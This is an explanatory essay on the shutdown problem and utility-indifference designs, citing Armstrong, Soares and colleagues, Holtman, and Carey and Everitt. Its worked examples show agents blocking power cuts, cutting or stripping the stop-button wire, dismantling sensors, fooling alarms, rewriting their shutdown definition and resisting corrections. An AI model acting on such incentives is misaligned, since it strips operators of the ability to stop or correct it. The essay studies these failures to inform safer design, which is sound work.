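# Specifying the shutdown event in an agent's world model

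## What does an agent that is indifferent to shutdown have to represent?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators order it to, tries neither to prevent nor to provoke the order, and otherwise does its work well. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that simple programs pose no difficulty, but agents do when they are general enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button.

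In one family of proposed solutions, called utility indifference, designers adjust the agent's utility function so that the agent gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. The event might be a button press, the arrival of a signal or a person's decision to stop the machine. Designers must define the event in terms that the agent's world model can express, and the agent is guaranteed to be indifferent only to the event as defined.

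### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

An expected-utility agent has a utility function and a world model. The utility function assigns a number to each way the world might go, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the agent's goal better. The agent uses its world model to predict what will happen given its actions. For each possible action, it works out the probability of each outcome, multiplies that probability by the outcome's utility, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

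*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a formal version. Its world model consists of possible states, observations and actions, together with the probabilities of each starting state, of each next state given the current state and action, and of each observation given the state. The model also has a fixed maximum length. The agent sees observations but never states, so its history contains only what it has observed and done, and it has to infer the states. A model's ontology is the set of objects, properties and states that make up its description of the world.

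Arbital's explanatory article *Utility indifference* shows how an agent can come to resist shutdown even if its goal doesn't mention survival. If an agent whose goal is to make paperclips predicts that there will be fewer paperclips after someone switches it off, then any action that makes a successful switch-off less likely scores higher, other things being equal. Writing a shutdown routine into the code does not help for long if the agent can modify itself, because removing the routine also leads to more paperclips. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and extends the point to changes of goal, since an agent given a new goal has, in terms of the old one, been shut down and replaced by a different agent.

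Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments where an agent can be on or off, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The proof uses symmetry: if the part of the environment down one path contains a copy of the part down another, then rewards that make the smaller part optimal can be rearranged among the states to make the larger part optimal. Shutdown is a very small part because it is a state that leads only back to itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) applies the result to an agent that can enter a left-hand room, a right-hand room or a shutdown state. Under most reward functions, entering one of the rooms is better for this agent than shutting down.

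The theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave trained systems to later work. Philosophers have since questioned how much it predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, so an action that serves one goal may not be the one its goals favour overall. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubts its predictive value, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Both objections concern how often agents would resist shutdown. Utility indifference is a precaution for an agent whose utility function nobody fully understands, and it is worth having even if only some of the functions the agent might have would favour staying on.

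### Correcting the utility function around one event

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person holding a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would just add a step to its plan and take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Designers could remove the reason for that step by making destruction worth exactly as much to the AI as successful defection. But they would have to know how much the AI values defection, and if they knew that, they would do better to set that value to zero or minus infinity.

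Armstrong's way round this is to leave the original utility function u as it is and correct it around a single event. Let X be a chance event with two outcomes, preferably a quantum measurement, and connect it to the explosives so that X = 1 almost certainly sets them off. Now consider all the possible worlds in which X happens, a possible world being one complete course that things might take. Put two of these worlds in the same group, E, if their histories are identical up to X. Each group splits into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. Write U(E₁) for the utility the agent would expect under u if it were certain that the real world lay in E₁, and U(E₀) likewise. The corrected utility function v equals u everywhere except in the E₁ worlds, where

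v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Subtracting U(E₁) brings the average utility over E₁ to zero, and adding U(E₀) raises it to the average over E₀. Suppose that after a particular history the AI expects a utility of 10 if the explosives stay quiet and 2 if they go off. Every world in E₁ then gains 8. The ranking of worlds within E₁ stays the same, and nothing changes in E₀, but the average is now 10 in both, so shifting probability between them doesn't change the agent's expected utility. Armstrong proves that, until X happens, an agent maximising v makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X = 1. The compensation term is the amount that such a construction adds to the agent's utility when the event occurs, set so that both outcomes have equal expected value.

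Grouping worlds by history keeps the correction up to date. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent, then wins the lottery and suddenly has much more to lose from shutdown. A single correction fixed in advance would then be too small. If the agent's prospects worsened sharply instead, the same correction would be too large, and the agent would have a reason to seek shutdown. Under v, the worlds in which the agent has won form their own groups, which have a larger correction.

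The agent's indifference attaches to a modeled event X, which is a condition in its world model or observations. Worlds in which X never happens keep their original utility. If someone cuts the power in one of those worlds, v contains nothing to make up for the loss. The power cut is an omitted shutdown, a real way of stopping the agent that falls outside the modeled event.

### Two actions and an observation

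Soares and colleagues restate the problem using a shutdown button. Their programmers have one utility function, Uₙ, for normal operation, which they do not fully trust, and another, Uₛ, that rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to apply Uₙ when nobody presses the button and Uₛ when somebody does.

An agent that assigns different utilities to shutdown and normal operation can have an incentive to prevent or cause shutdown. Suppose normal operation has a utility of 10, shutdown has a utility of 4, and the chance of a button press is one half. Leaving the programmers alone then has an expected utility of 7. Deceiving them might lower the utility of normal operation to 9 and cut the chance of a press to one in ten, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent deceives them. If shutdown had a utility of 20, the agent would try to get the button pressed,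 perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

The repair uses a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. It then makes one observation, o, out of a finite set O. Some of the observations in O indicate that somebody has pressed the button, and these form the subset Press. Finally the agent takes a second action, a₂. Its utility function is

U = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if o is not in Press,

U = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o is in Press,

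with the compensation term

f(a₁) = 𝔼(Uₙ | o not in Press; a₁) − 𝔼(Uₛ | o in Press; a₁).

Here 𝔼 means expected value, the vertical bar means "given that", and the semicolon introduces the action the agent has taken. The first half of f adds the utility the agent would have expected from normal operation, and the second half subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown. In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6 if the agent leaves the programmers alone and 9 − 4 = 5 if it deceives them. The totals are then 10 and 9, whatever the chance of a press, so the agent no longer gains by deceiving them. Once the agent has observed a press, a₂ cannot change f, so the agent takes the second action that ranks highest under Uₛ, which is to shut down.

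The general proof has two cases. If o is not in Press, the expected utility of a₁ is 𝔼(Uₙ | o not in Press; a₁). If o is in Press, the two expectations of Uₛ cancel and leave the same expression, which does not depend on the probability of Press. Before the observation, the agent therefore chooses exactly as an agent maximising Uₙ would if it were certain that Press would not occur, even if it actually puts the chance of a press at ninety per cent. The designers have deliberately left the button press out of its planning world, the model in which it evaluates its options.

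Soares and colleagues give an example of the odd results of planning this way. An agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the expected value given no press rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. It also won't give up any utility, however little, to ensure that its successors obey the button. Successors are copies, subagents or modified versions that the agent creates and that act after it. Disobedient successors make the shutdown case worse under Uₛ, but f rises by the same amount and cancels the loss.

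The arm is useful because an unpressed button is evidence about the coin. A later variant avoids this by replacing conditioning with intervention, where do(X = x) means computing what would follow if something outside the model set X to x, ignoring whatever normally causes X. Carey and Everitt (2023) call this causal indifference in *Human Control*. Their agent maximises the expected value of Uₙ under do(no press) plus that of Uₛ under do(press), so it gains nothing from influencing the button but does prepare for shutdown. The drawback, according to the post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, is that the agent plans as if the state of the button had no connection with anyone's intention to press it.

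### What the designer has to supply

Each construction takes the event as an input. To compute v, someone must first specify, for every possible world, whether X happens, with what outcome, and which other worlds share that world's history up to that point. In the model of Soares and colleagues, Press sorts the observations into the two cases of U and appears again in both halves of f. The version with do() requires a variable for the press and a causal model in which the agent can cut that variable off from its usual causes. The proofs show that the agent is indifferent to whichever event it is given, and they would hold even if that event were useless. Armstrong mentions the future value of the stock market as a possible X. An agent built with that X would be indifferent to share prices but would still have good reason to tamper with the detonator.

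Armstrong and O'Rourke define an event as an indicator, a function that takes a complete history and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the event happened in that history. Events that are indistinguishable in the agent's model therefore share one indicator. In their running example, a robot serves drinks at a concert, and in its model a customer can get a drink only if the robot hands one over. "The robot serves a drink" and "the customer has a drink" then have the same indicator, although a person would describe them differently. The same could happen with a stop button. If the agent's model includes no way to produce a stop signal except a person pressing the button, the press and the signal share one indicator, and the formula does not specify which one the designer meant.

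They also assume that the agent knows and uses the true model of its world. When its model is only an estimate, they advise doing the whole calculation with that estimate. This is sound advice, because a compensation term computed from any other model would not balance the agent's own expectations. But it makes the agent indifferent to a variable in its model, and does not guarantee that the variable matches what it is supposed to stand for in the world. That match is called symbol grounding. The designer also needs a pointer, which is whatever links a concept such as "the button is pressed" to the matching part of the agent's model.

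More recent work by Hudson starts from the same kind of input. The agent can refuse changes to its goal without penalty. If it accepts one, it receives the reward it would have received for refusing, plus a small bonus, so it loses nothing by accepting a shutdown request. The definition of success covers updates sent through "designated channels", and the designer has to provide a function that marks the states in which such a signal has arrived.

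Armstrong saw this difficulty in the original proposal. The change to u is simple, but it requires a division of possible worlds that humans are unlikely to manage. The AI would be much better at the task, but leaving it to the AI is potentially dangerous, especially while the AI is revising its own design and its picture of the world. One clear source of danger seems to be that the AI is maximising u until the correction is in place, and some ways of drawing the groups will serve u better than others. As reassurance, Armstrong points out that the division can start coarse and become finer later, and that humans can check, at whatever level of detail they can follow, that the corrected utilities on the two sides of X are equal. That check would expose a mistake in the arithmetic but not a badly chosen X, because the two sides are equal for every X by construction.

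Even if the shutdown event is specified correctly, designers must still specify the behaviour that should follow it and how the event leads to that behaviour. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have Uₛ, but call this assumption unrealistic because an agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once. Carey and Everitt use separate variables for the human's request, the agent's decision whether to obey it, and the actual shutdown of the agent and any subagents. An agent can decide to obey a request and still fail to shut down because subagents it built earlier keep running. The request can also be a pulled plug, which stops the agent whatever it decides. To analyse utility indifference, Carey and Everitt have to assume that the agent will still be able to obey after any first action its objective might recommend. For the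 version with do(), they need to assume only that some course of action keeps obedience possible.

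## What does the agent do about shutdowns its definition leaves out?

An agent has a reason to prevent omitted shutdowns, because no compensation term makes up for them. The model of Soares and colleagues shows how strong that reason is. Their agent's planning world contains no button presses, but it does contain power cuts and every other omitted shutdown. Let V be the value of running without interruption, D the value the agent loses if an omitted shutdown stops it, and q the probability of an omitted shutdown given that the modeled event does not occur. Then

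𝔼(Uₙ | o not in Press; a₁) = V − qD.

Suppose a precaution lowers q by r, which adds rD to this total, but taking it subtracts c. The net change is rD − c, so the agent will take the precaution whenever c is less than rD.

### A button and a power cut

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent gets 100 if it keeps running and 0 if something stops it. Its designers included the button in the modeled shutdown event but forgot about power cuts. If nobody presses the button, the chance of a power cut is 2%.

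| First action | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.98 × 100 | 98 |
| Block the power cut at a cost of 1 | 1.00 × 100 − 1 | 99 |
| Block the button at a cost of 1 | 0.98 × 100 − 1 | 97 |

The agent blocks the power cut and leaves the button alone. These scores do not depend on the chance of a button press, so making the agent indifferent to the button also gives it a stronger reason to protect its power supply. An uncorrected agent that expects a press with a probability of 90% and cannot prevent it will probably stop soon anyway. Blocking the power cut therefore adds only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to its score, which is less than the 1 that blocking subtracts. The corrected agent plans as if nobody will press the button, so for it blocking adds the full 2.

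Most owners would be glad of a backup battery, but the calculation treats a lightning strike the same way as an operator who pulls the plug because the button has failed. Thorstad restates the shutdown problem relative to specified circumstances, since the desirable behaviour may differ between them, and replaces the button with a more general shutdown request. Under that version, designers could deliberately leave out accidents, but they would still have to specify which power cuts count as requests.

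Instead of using a battery, the agent might build a device that detects a failing power supply and presses the button just before the power goes out, much as Soares and colleagues' agent built an arm that pressed its own button after bad news. Suppose the device lowers the agent's score by 0.1, which is less than the battery does. With the device, the button stays unpressed only if the power stays on, so an agent that conditions on no press expects a score of 99.9. It still shuts down when the power fails, but its definition now covers that shutdown because the button is pressed first. An agent that plans with do(no press) gains nothing from the device, because holding the button unpressed leaves the chance of a power failure at 2%. It expects 97.9 with the device and 99 with the battery, so it chooses the battery.

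### Why not add a penalty?

Designers who notice the battery might add a penalty for interfering with the power supply. Soares and colleagues considered explicit penalties for deception, for blocking access to the button and for building agents without buttons. They found the approach unsatisfactory because an agent that expects its programmers to change its goals still gains by misleading them. If the programmers penalise deception, the agent has reason to look for exotic ways to influence their beliefs that the definition of "deception" does not cover. Even if the programmers expect this search to fail, they have written a program that will harm them if the search succeeds. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

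In the example, a penalty of 10 for touching the power supply would rule out the battery. But reducing q to zero is still worth 2 to the agent, so it will take any unpenalised route that requires giving up less than 2, such as renting a second computer on another electricity grid. Adding the power cut to the modeled event works better, because the compensation term then covers power cuts too and the agent gains nothing by avoiding them. It still gains by avoiding any shutdown the new definition omits. If other causes could stop it with a probability of 0.1%, it will give up as much as 0.1 to remove them. This incentive is much weaker, but it grows with D. If the agent's prospects improved a hundredfold, it would give up as much as 10 for the same precaution.

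### When the definition includes too much

Designers can also make the opposite mistake and include a harmless event in the definition. Suppose they count the building's fire alarm as a press of the shutdown button, although the alarm nearly always sounds because of a test. The agent would then shut down at every test.

A less obvious problem comes from what Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief, which means behaving as if an event could never happen. They compare two agents that are offered bets on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails, so it bets against heads at any odds. The other has no such belief, but its reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads, so losing the bet doesn't lower its reward and it accepts the same bets. Similarly, the compensation term makes the agent act much as if the alarm could never sound. If running is worth 100 and saving its work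 lowers the score by 1, the agent scores 100 without saving and 99 with saving, even if the alarm sounds every week, so it never saves its work.

An agent that conditions on the absence of an alarm also neglects whatever usually causes alarms. If no alarm sounds, there is probably no fire, so precautions against fire look like a waste. If the agent plans under do(no alarm) instead, the world it plans for still contains fires, because silencing an alarm from outside doesn't prevent a fire. Conditioning also gives the agent a reason to set off the fire alarm whenever a project goes badly, since this would raise its score just as pressing its own button would. The alarm is harmless in itself, but setting it off for this reason can cause real trouble for the people in the building.

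Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, prefers compensation to making the AI falsely believe that nobody will ever press the button, partly because false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. With compensation, the agent's beliefs stay accurate, but it still plans for a world that differs from the real one, so each event that designers wrongly include in the shutdown definition makes the agent somewhat worse at its job. If they wrongly omit an event, the agent may work against its operators, so designers have some reason to include an event when in doubt. They cannot include everything, because the agent would then plan for a world quite unlike its own.

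### Tampering with the sensor

In all of these cases, the agent uses the definition as given. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the measurement itself, from exploiting a measure that works as designed but captures its purpose badly. The two problems need different solutions. An indifferent agent could influence the person who decides or interfere with the relay between button and agent. It could also change what counts as the event by altering its sensor, altering the rule that decides which observations count as presses, or building a successor with a different rule.

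Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model sensor tampering with a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent that can replace any observation with another. The agent sends the box a program along with each ordinary action. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use it:

- A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward signal contained in its observations, programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. It does this at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.
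- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal refers only to observations, has the box show it that it has reached the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent has the box produce a predictable sequence.
- A knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns more from the world than from a program it wrote itself.

Power cuts aside, an agent that is indifferent to its button has no reason to use a box that turns "pressed" into "unpressed". Without the box, the agent expects 100 whether or not anybody presses the button. With the box, it never observes a press, keeps running, and also expects 100. But it has no reason to keep its sensor working either. If it can gain 0.01 by reusing the sensor's parts, it scores 100.01 by taking the sensor apart.

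Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes such a game. The designers have hard-coded an agent to obey shutdown instructions in certain "button states", and shutting down gives it the reward it would have expected from continuing. In 10% of cases its reward function contains a sign error. If avoiding the button state reduces its reward by a trivial amount, the faulty agent enters that state and a human can stop it. If avoiding the state increases its reward by a trivial amount, perhaps because the button's hardware has some other use, the agent avoids it. Then no strategy gives the human a positive expected reward, because one case in twenty ends in a loss of 50 and the human can gain at most 2. Armstrong (2015) likewise warns that the AI may dismantle the button for raw materials, and that designers therefore need to combine indifference with more active measures.

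A rule for breaking ties does not help much. Carey points out that if an agent were kept exactly indifferent at all times, its choice of action would often be undefined. If a human decided in every such case, the agent would defer whenever it could affect the chance of shutdown, and making it autonomous would have little point. A tie-breaking rule also would not stop an agent that had even 0.01 to gain.

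Leaving a shutdown out of the definition can help the operators. Suppose they want to press the button in 10% of cases and will pull the plug if the agent does not respond. An agent that has dismantled its sensor then keeps running only 90% of the time and scores 90.01 instead of 100, so it does better to leave the sensor in place. This protection fails if the agent can easily secure the plug. It also fails if the agent plans with do(no press), because it then expects the operators to want a shutdown, and to pull the plug, equally often whether or not its sensor works.

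Agents may tamper with their sensors for reasons unrelated to shutdown. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid world in which an agent gets a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. The agent can get more reward by adding fake diamonds to its view, which the paper compares to taping pictures over a camera lens. If the stop signal arrives through the same camera, the pictures may block it too. Blinding itself usually makes an agent plan worse, because it needs its observations to plan. But an agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no use for information about presses.

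One remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations, as Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent then gains nothing from seeing something it knows is only a picture. For a stop button, the modeled event would be the agent's belief that somebody has pressed it, so altering the sensor's reading after a press would achieve nothing. The agent could still arrange not to find out, since without a sensor it could only estimate the probability of a press. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and that those beliefs are limited to what its past actions and observations reveal. The beliefs must also be accurate. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and gets shot trying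 to dry their hair.

### Rewriting the rule

If the agent can edit its own code, it could remove an observation from Press. The usual reply is that an agent has no reason to rewrite its definition if it judges every future by its current one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) by comparing three kinds of agent.

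A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so its best plan is to install a function that gives everything the maximum score. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but does not realise that a modification will change its later choices, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would behave. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts later will also be optimal by its original utility function. Their example is a chess program that discovers a command that sets its utility to 1. A realistic agent does not use the command, because its future self would stop trying to win.

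*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, for agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single stream of rewards, no reward function satisfies all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria throughout a certain class of environments. These environments include a shutdown action and an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. Such an agent counts the replacement rewards as real, whereas a realistic agent would judge the switch by its old reward function and see no gain in it.

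The realistic agent's theorem gives much less assurance about a shutdown definition than about a game of chess. Suppose that normal operation is worth 100, and that once somebody has pressed the button, shutting down is worth 4 and failing to shut down is worth 0. The compensation term is then 100 − 4 = 96. If the agent deletes the press from its list, its later self will ignore the button. The present definition counts this as failing to shut down, so expected shutdown utility falls from 4 to 0, but the compensation term rises from 96 to 100. The total is 100 in both cases. Under its present definition, the agent is therefore indifferent to rewriting the rule, and it will shorten the list if doing so saves computation worth 0.01. The theorem does not strictly cover this agent, because it assumes that utility does not depend on self-modifications, and here the compensation term does.

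Hibbard had shown earlier that an agent will not modify its utility function if it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected utility. That condition would preserve the definition in an exact tie but not against a saving of 0.01, which is a strict increase.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the 2016 result. They assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. They also don't address tampering with observations, so their chess program might still alter the chessboard software to report a win. In their later work on reward tampering, they also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

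Armstrong described a similar exception in 2010, when discussing AIs that improve themselves. Armstrong's paper treats the correction as a filter that turns the utility function u into v. Applying the filter to v again changes nothing, so designers can check a later version of the function by seeing whether the filter changes it. Armstrong expects a self-improving AI to keep choosing functions that pass this check unless it has an outside reason not to, such as another agent having sworn to blow up every AI with such a function. But Armstrong warns that this is "not automatically true", and that the AI might raise the utility of defecting in worlds where the modeled event never happens. The new function would still pass the check, because the filter doesn't change utilities in those worlds.

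### Building a successor

An agent that cannot edit its own code may still write code for something else. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. The compensation term cancels any utility lost to disobedient machines after a press, so the agent will leave out a safe halt to save 0.01 utility in normal operation, even if this lowers utility in the shutdown case by 1,000. The same reasoning applies to a successor that obeys a different button, or one that counts fewer observations as a press.

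In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) tries to supply the missing incentive. In the running example, an agent runs a car factory, and people can press a button to order it to stop making petrol cars. Without correction, the agent diverts some of the factory's capacity to lobbying for the button to be pressed later. Holtman's safety layer removes this incentive and gives the agent a new one to protect key elements of the layer. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and Holtman accepts that strong enough forces in a hostile universe could break the layer. Hudson also treats newly created agents as a separate requirement, which the basic construction does not meet but an extension addresses.

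### Correcting a mistake in the definition

An agent that protects its definition will also protect the mistakes in it. Suppose the designers of the agent with the forgotten power cut want to add power cuts to the modeled event before the agent has bought its battery. If they leave the definition alone, the agent will buy the battery and score 99. If they amend it, the agent's later self will have no reason to buy a battery, an outcome that scores 98 under the present definition. The agent will therefore give up as much as 1 point to prevent the amendment. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2016 paper that a realistic agent resists attempts to correct a badly specified utility function.

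Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering offers an alternative. In another grid world, the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, and it receives the correct function if it visits the user. An agent that considers how its later self would behave avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions does not avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. But it has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. The researchers say the choice between the two designs depends on whether this protection matters more than letting the user change the function.

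In the 2015 paper, Armstrong compensates the agent for the change itself. When an agent with utility function u accepts a new function v, its total becomes

v − 𝔼(v | the change goes through) + 𝔼(u | the change is blocked) + C,

where C is a constant left over from earlier changes. If the agent expected 99 under the old definition, it still expects 99 after the amendment, whatever the new definition would have given it. It gains nothing by resisting or by encouraging the change.

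This covers only the updates that designers have programmed the agent to accept. The restriction is deliberate, because the agent shouldn't let just anyone rewrite its values. But designers then have to define a legitimate update, and they can leave something out of that definition too. The agent has no reason to resist if they send the amendment about power cuts through the approved channel. But if that channel has failed and they open the agent's case to rewrite its memory directly, the agent will again accept a loss of up to 1 to stop them.

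## Should the event be the button, the wire or the received signal?

An order to stop passes through a chain of causes. Someone pushes a button, the button closes a circuit, and a wire carries a signal to the agent's computer. The signal changes the value in an input register, a small store for incoming data, and the agent observes the press when its program reads that value. An agent that plans with do() treats these as separate events, though a designer could easily treat them as one because, if every part works, either all of them happen or none does.

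Computing do(X = x) cuts X off from its causes but leaves its effects as they are. Suppose X is one link in the chain and the agent plans as if X will stay inactive. In the world it plans for, parts before X cannot stop it, so it values them only for their other uses. Parts after X behave as they do in reality, including any faults. If a fault there can stop the agent, the agent has reason to prevent the fault or remove the part.

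| Link that stays inactive in the planning world | What the agent no longer needs to influence | What can still stop it in the planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on the button | Whether anyone decides to press | A book falling on the button; faults in the button, wire or register |
| Button | Hands and falling books | Faults in the wire or register |
| Signal on the wire | The button, and interference on the wire | Faults in the register |
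| Register | Everything outside the computer | Errors in the program that reads the register |
| Observation | The whole chain | Shutdowns that need no observation, such as a power cut |

Moving the event further down the chain, from the button towards the received signal, leaves the agent fewer faults to guard against but more equipment that it has no reason to maintain.

### Cutting the wire and stripping the copper

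The following two cases and their numbers are invented. In both, running is worth 100 to the agent and being stopped is worth 0.

In the false-alarm case, the agent plans under do(button unpressed). Interference on the wire produces a stop signal 1% of the time, so the agent expects 0.99 × 100 = 99 if it leaves the wire alone. Cutting the wire subtracts 0.2 but removes the false alarms, which gives 100 − 0.2 = 99.8. The agent cuts the wire because nobody presses the button in the world it plans for, so every stop signal there is a false alarm.

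In the copper case, the agent plans under do(no signal received). This rules out false alarms as well as real presses, so the agent expects 100 whatever state the wire is in. It therefore has no reason either to disable the wire to avoid shutdown or to keep it working. If the copper is worth 0.1, stripping the wire gives 100.1, so the agent strips it.

Either way, the operators now have a button that does nothing. Arbital's article on utility indifference lists three requirements for such a switch: the agent should not want to prevent a press, should not want to cause one, and should want to preserve the switch and its behaviour. Both agents meet the first two requirements, but neither wants to preserve the switch.

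The copper case is easier to fix. In the false-alarm case, the wire is a source of omitted shutdowns, so the agent's reason to cut it grows with what the agent stands to lose. Designers could install a better wire, but its false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.2% to keep the agent from cutting it, and lower still if running were worth more to the agent. In the copper case, the agent gains 0.1 from cutting the wire regardless of how much running is worth, and designers can remove this incentive by making copper easier to get elsewhere.

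### An agent with an input terminal

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, places the event at the received signal and runs into the copper problem. Holtman's design assumes that operators expect to get the agent's reward function wrong at first. They correct it through an input terminal while the agent runs, and the terminal can have an emergency button that sends a reward function prepared for stopping the agent. Holtman divides the agent's environment into the digital signal that its compute core (the hardware that runs its program) receives from the terminal, and everything else, including the terminal's atoms.

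Without further precautions, such a terminal is dangerous. Suppose the agent scores each future step with whatever reward function the terminal supplies at that step. If it can either make 10 paperclips now or use its actuators to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step, it will enter the new function. If people stand in the way, fighting them is worthwhile to the agent even with a 1% chance of winning, because the reward is so large.

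Holtman's safer agent uses a planning world in which the present reward function scores every future step, whatever the terminal sends later. The agent therefore gains nothing by entering the huge function, so it makes paperclips. It still accepts corrections because at each real step it builds a new planning world from the latest signal. Holtman's earlier agent behaves in exactly the same way but uses a balancing term, similar to the compensation term, in its reward function. Removing the signal's influence from a diagram makes the same safety property easier to see.

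The diagram also allows an exact definition of indifference. Its nodes stand for variables, such as the signal at step 3, and its arrows show which variables influence which. The agent is indifferent to a node if replacing the rule that sets the node's value with any other rule would leave the agent's expected utility unchanged. Often the arrows alone are enough to show this. If the agent's decisions influence a node, but no path along the arrows leads from a decision through that node to a reward, the agent is indifferent to the node.

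This definition covers all future terminal signals but not the terminal itself. The agent could still gain reward by turning the terminal's atoms into spare parts for its paperclip machinery, or into paperclips. Holtman therefore proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of parts and scrap metal that is closer. These arrangements have to exist in the real world because the agent learns its planning world from it. Holtman also advises making their purpose obvious so that the agent is less likely to model them wrongly.

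The planning world also contains people, who can type corrections into their terminal, but the corrections have no effect. In simulations that Holtman ran for earlier work, the people in such a planning world ended up physically attacking the agent. The real operators have a working terminal and so don't have this reason to attack, but an agent that expects an attack may act on that expectation. Holtman warns that making the people in the planning world stronger could make this agent more dangerous, even though it might deter other agents from starting a fight.

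### Guarding the registers

Distance does not protect parts that the agent needs nearby, such as its own input registers. In another of Holtman's examples, a sensor counts paperclips and sends the total to a register in the compute core, which the reward function reads. If the agent models its hardware well enough, it can raise its reward by making paperclips, altering the sensor or writing a large number into the register. Writing into the register could damage whatever lies in the way, including the software that makes the agent stop. The agent's model gives it almost no reason to care about the atoms between its input and output registers.

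Holtman first limits the reward from tampering. The reward function ignores any count above, say, 5,000 paperclips per step, so no plan can collect more than some total B. Alarm sensors then guard safety zones around the compute core and the paperclip counter, and any breach they detect lowers the reward by β times B. If the agent finds a plan with a 99% chance of going undetected and β = 200, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200 × B = 2B. The plan can gain at most B, so the agent leaves the registers alone.

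The alarm is itself a proxy signal, and a very capable agent might find an easy way to fool it. Raising β further would lead the agent to build defences around the zones to prevent accidental breaches, and these could injure bystanders. Holtman instead suggests a honeypot, which is a button in a third zone that gives more reward than B. The penalty for breaching this zone is higher than the button's reward but lower than the penalties for the other zones, so an agent that learns to fool the sensors would go for this button first. Pressing it shuts the agent down in reality but not in its planning world, so the agent does not foresee the shutdown.

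These measures are the kind of penalties and bribes that Soares and colleagues distrusted. Holtman argues that no mechanism can provably reduce the risk of tampering to zero in a complex environment, so designers need several that are unlikely to fail together.

One of Holtman's smaller suggestions, meant to protect the links from the sensors, is also useful for the wire. The compute core could expect a regular encrypted message, or heartbeat, that would take astronomical resources to forge. Suppose the stop button interrupts a heartbeat, and the agent stops whenever the heartbeat does. In the copper case, the agent still strips the wire because it plans as if the heartbeat will continue, but stripping the wire really stops the heartbeat and therefore the agent. Its owners lose some working time and some copper, but they keep control. In the false-alarm case, cutting the wire would stop the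 agent in its planning world too, so it leaves the wire connected. It would still gain by forging the heartbeat, and only the encryption prevents that.

### Two subagents with a veto each

Both wires are in danger because the agent plans only for the world without a press. Suppose a tripped circuit breaker has disabled the button, and the agent could reset the breaker before starting work. An agent that is sure nobody will press the button would consider this a waste of time. If it instead planned as though the chance of a press were fixed at 50%, it would spend a little time resetting the breaker so that it would know whether to shut down.

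Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, propose an agent made of two subagents, each a complete planner with its own utility function. The work subagent maximises ordinary utility under do(button unpressed). The shutdown subagent maximises a utility function that rewards shutting down, under do(button pressed). The subagents must agree on every action, and if either vetoes one, the agent takes a default action.

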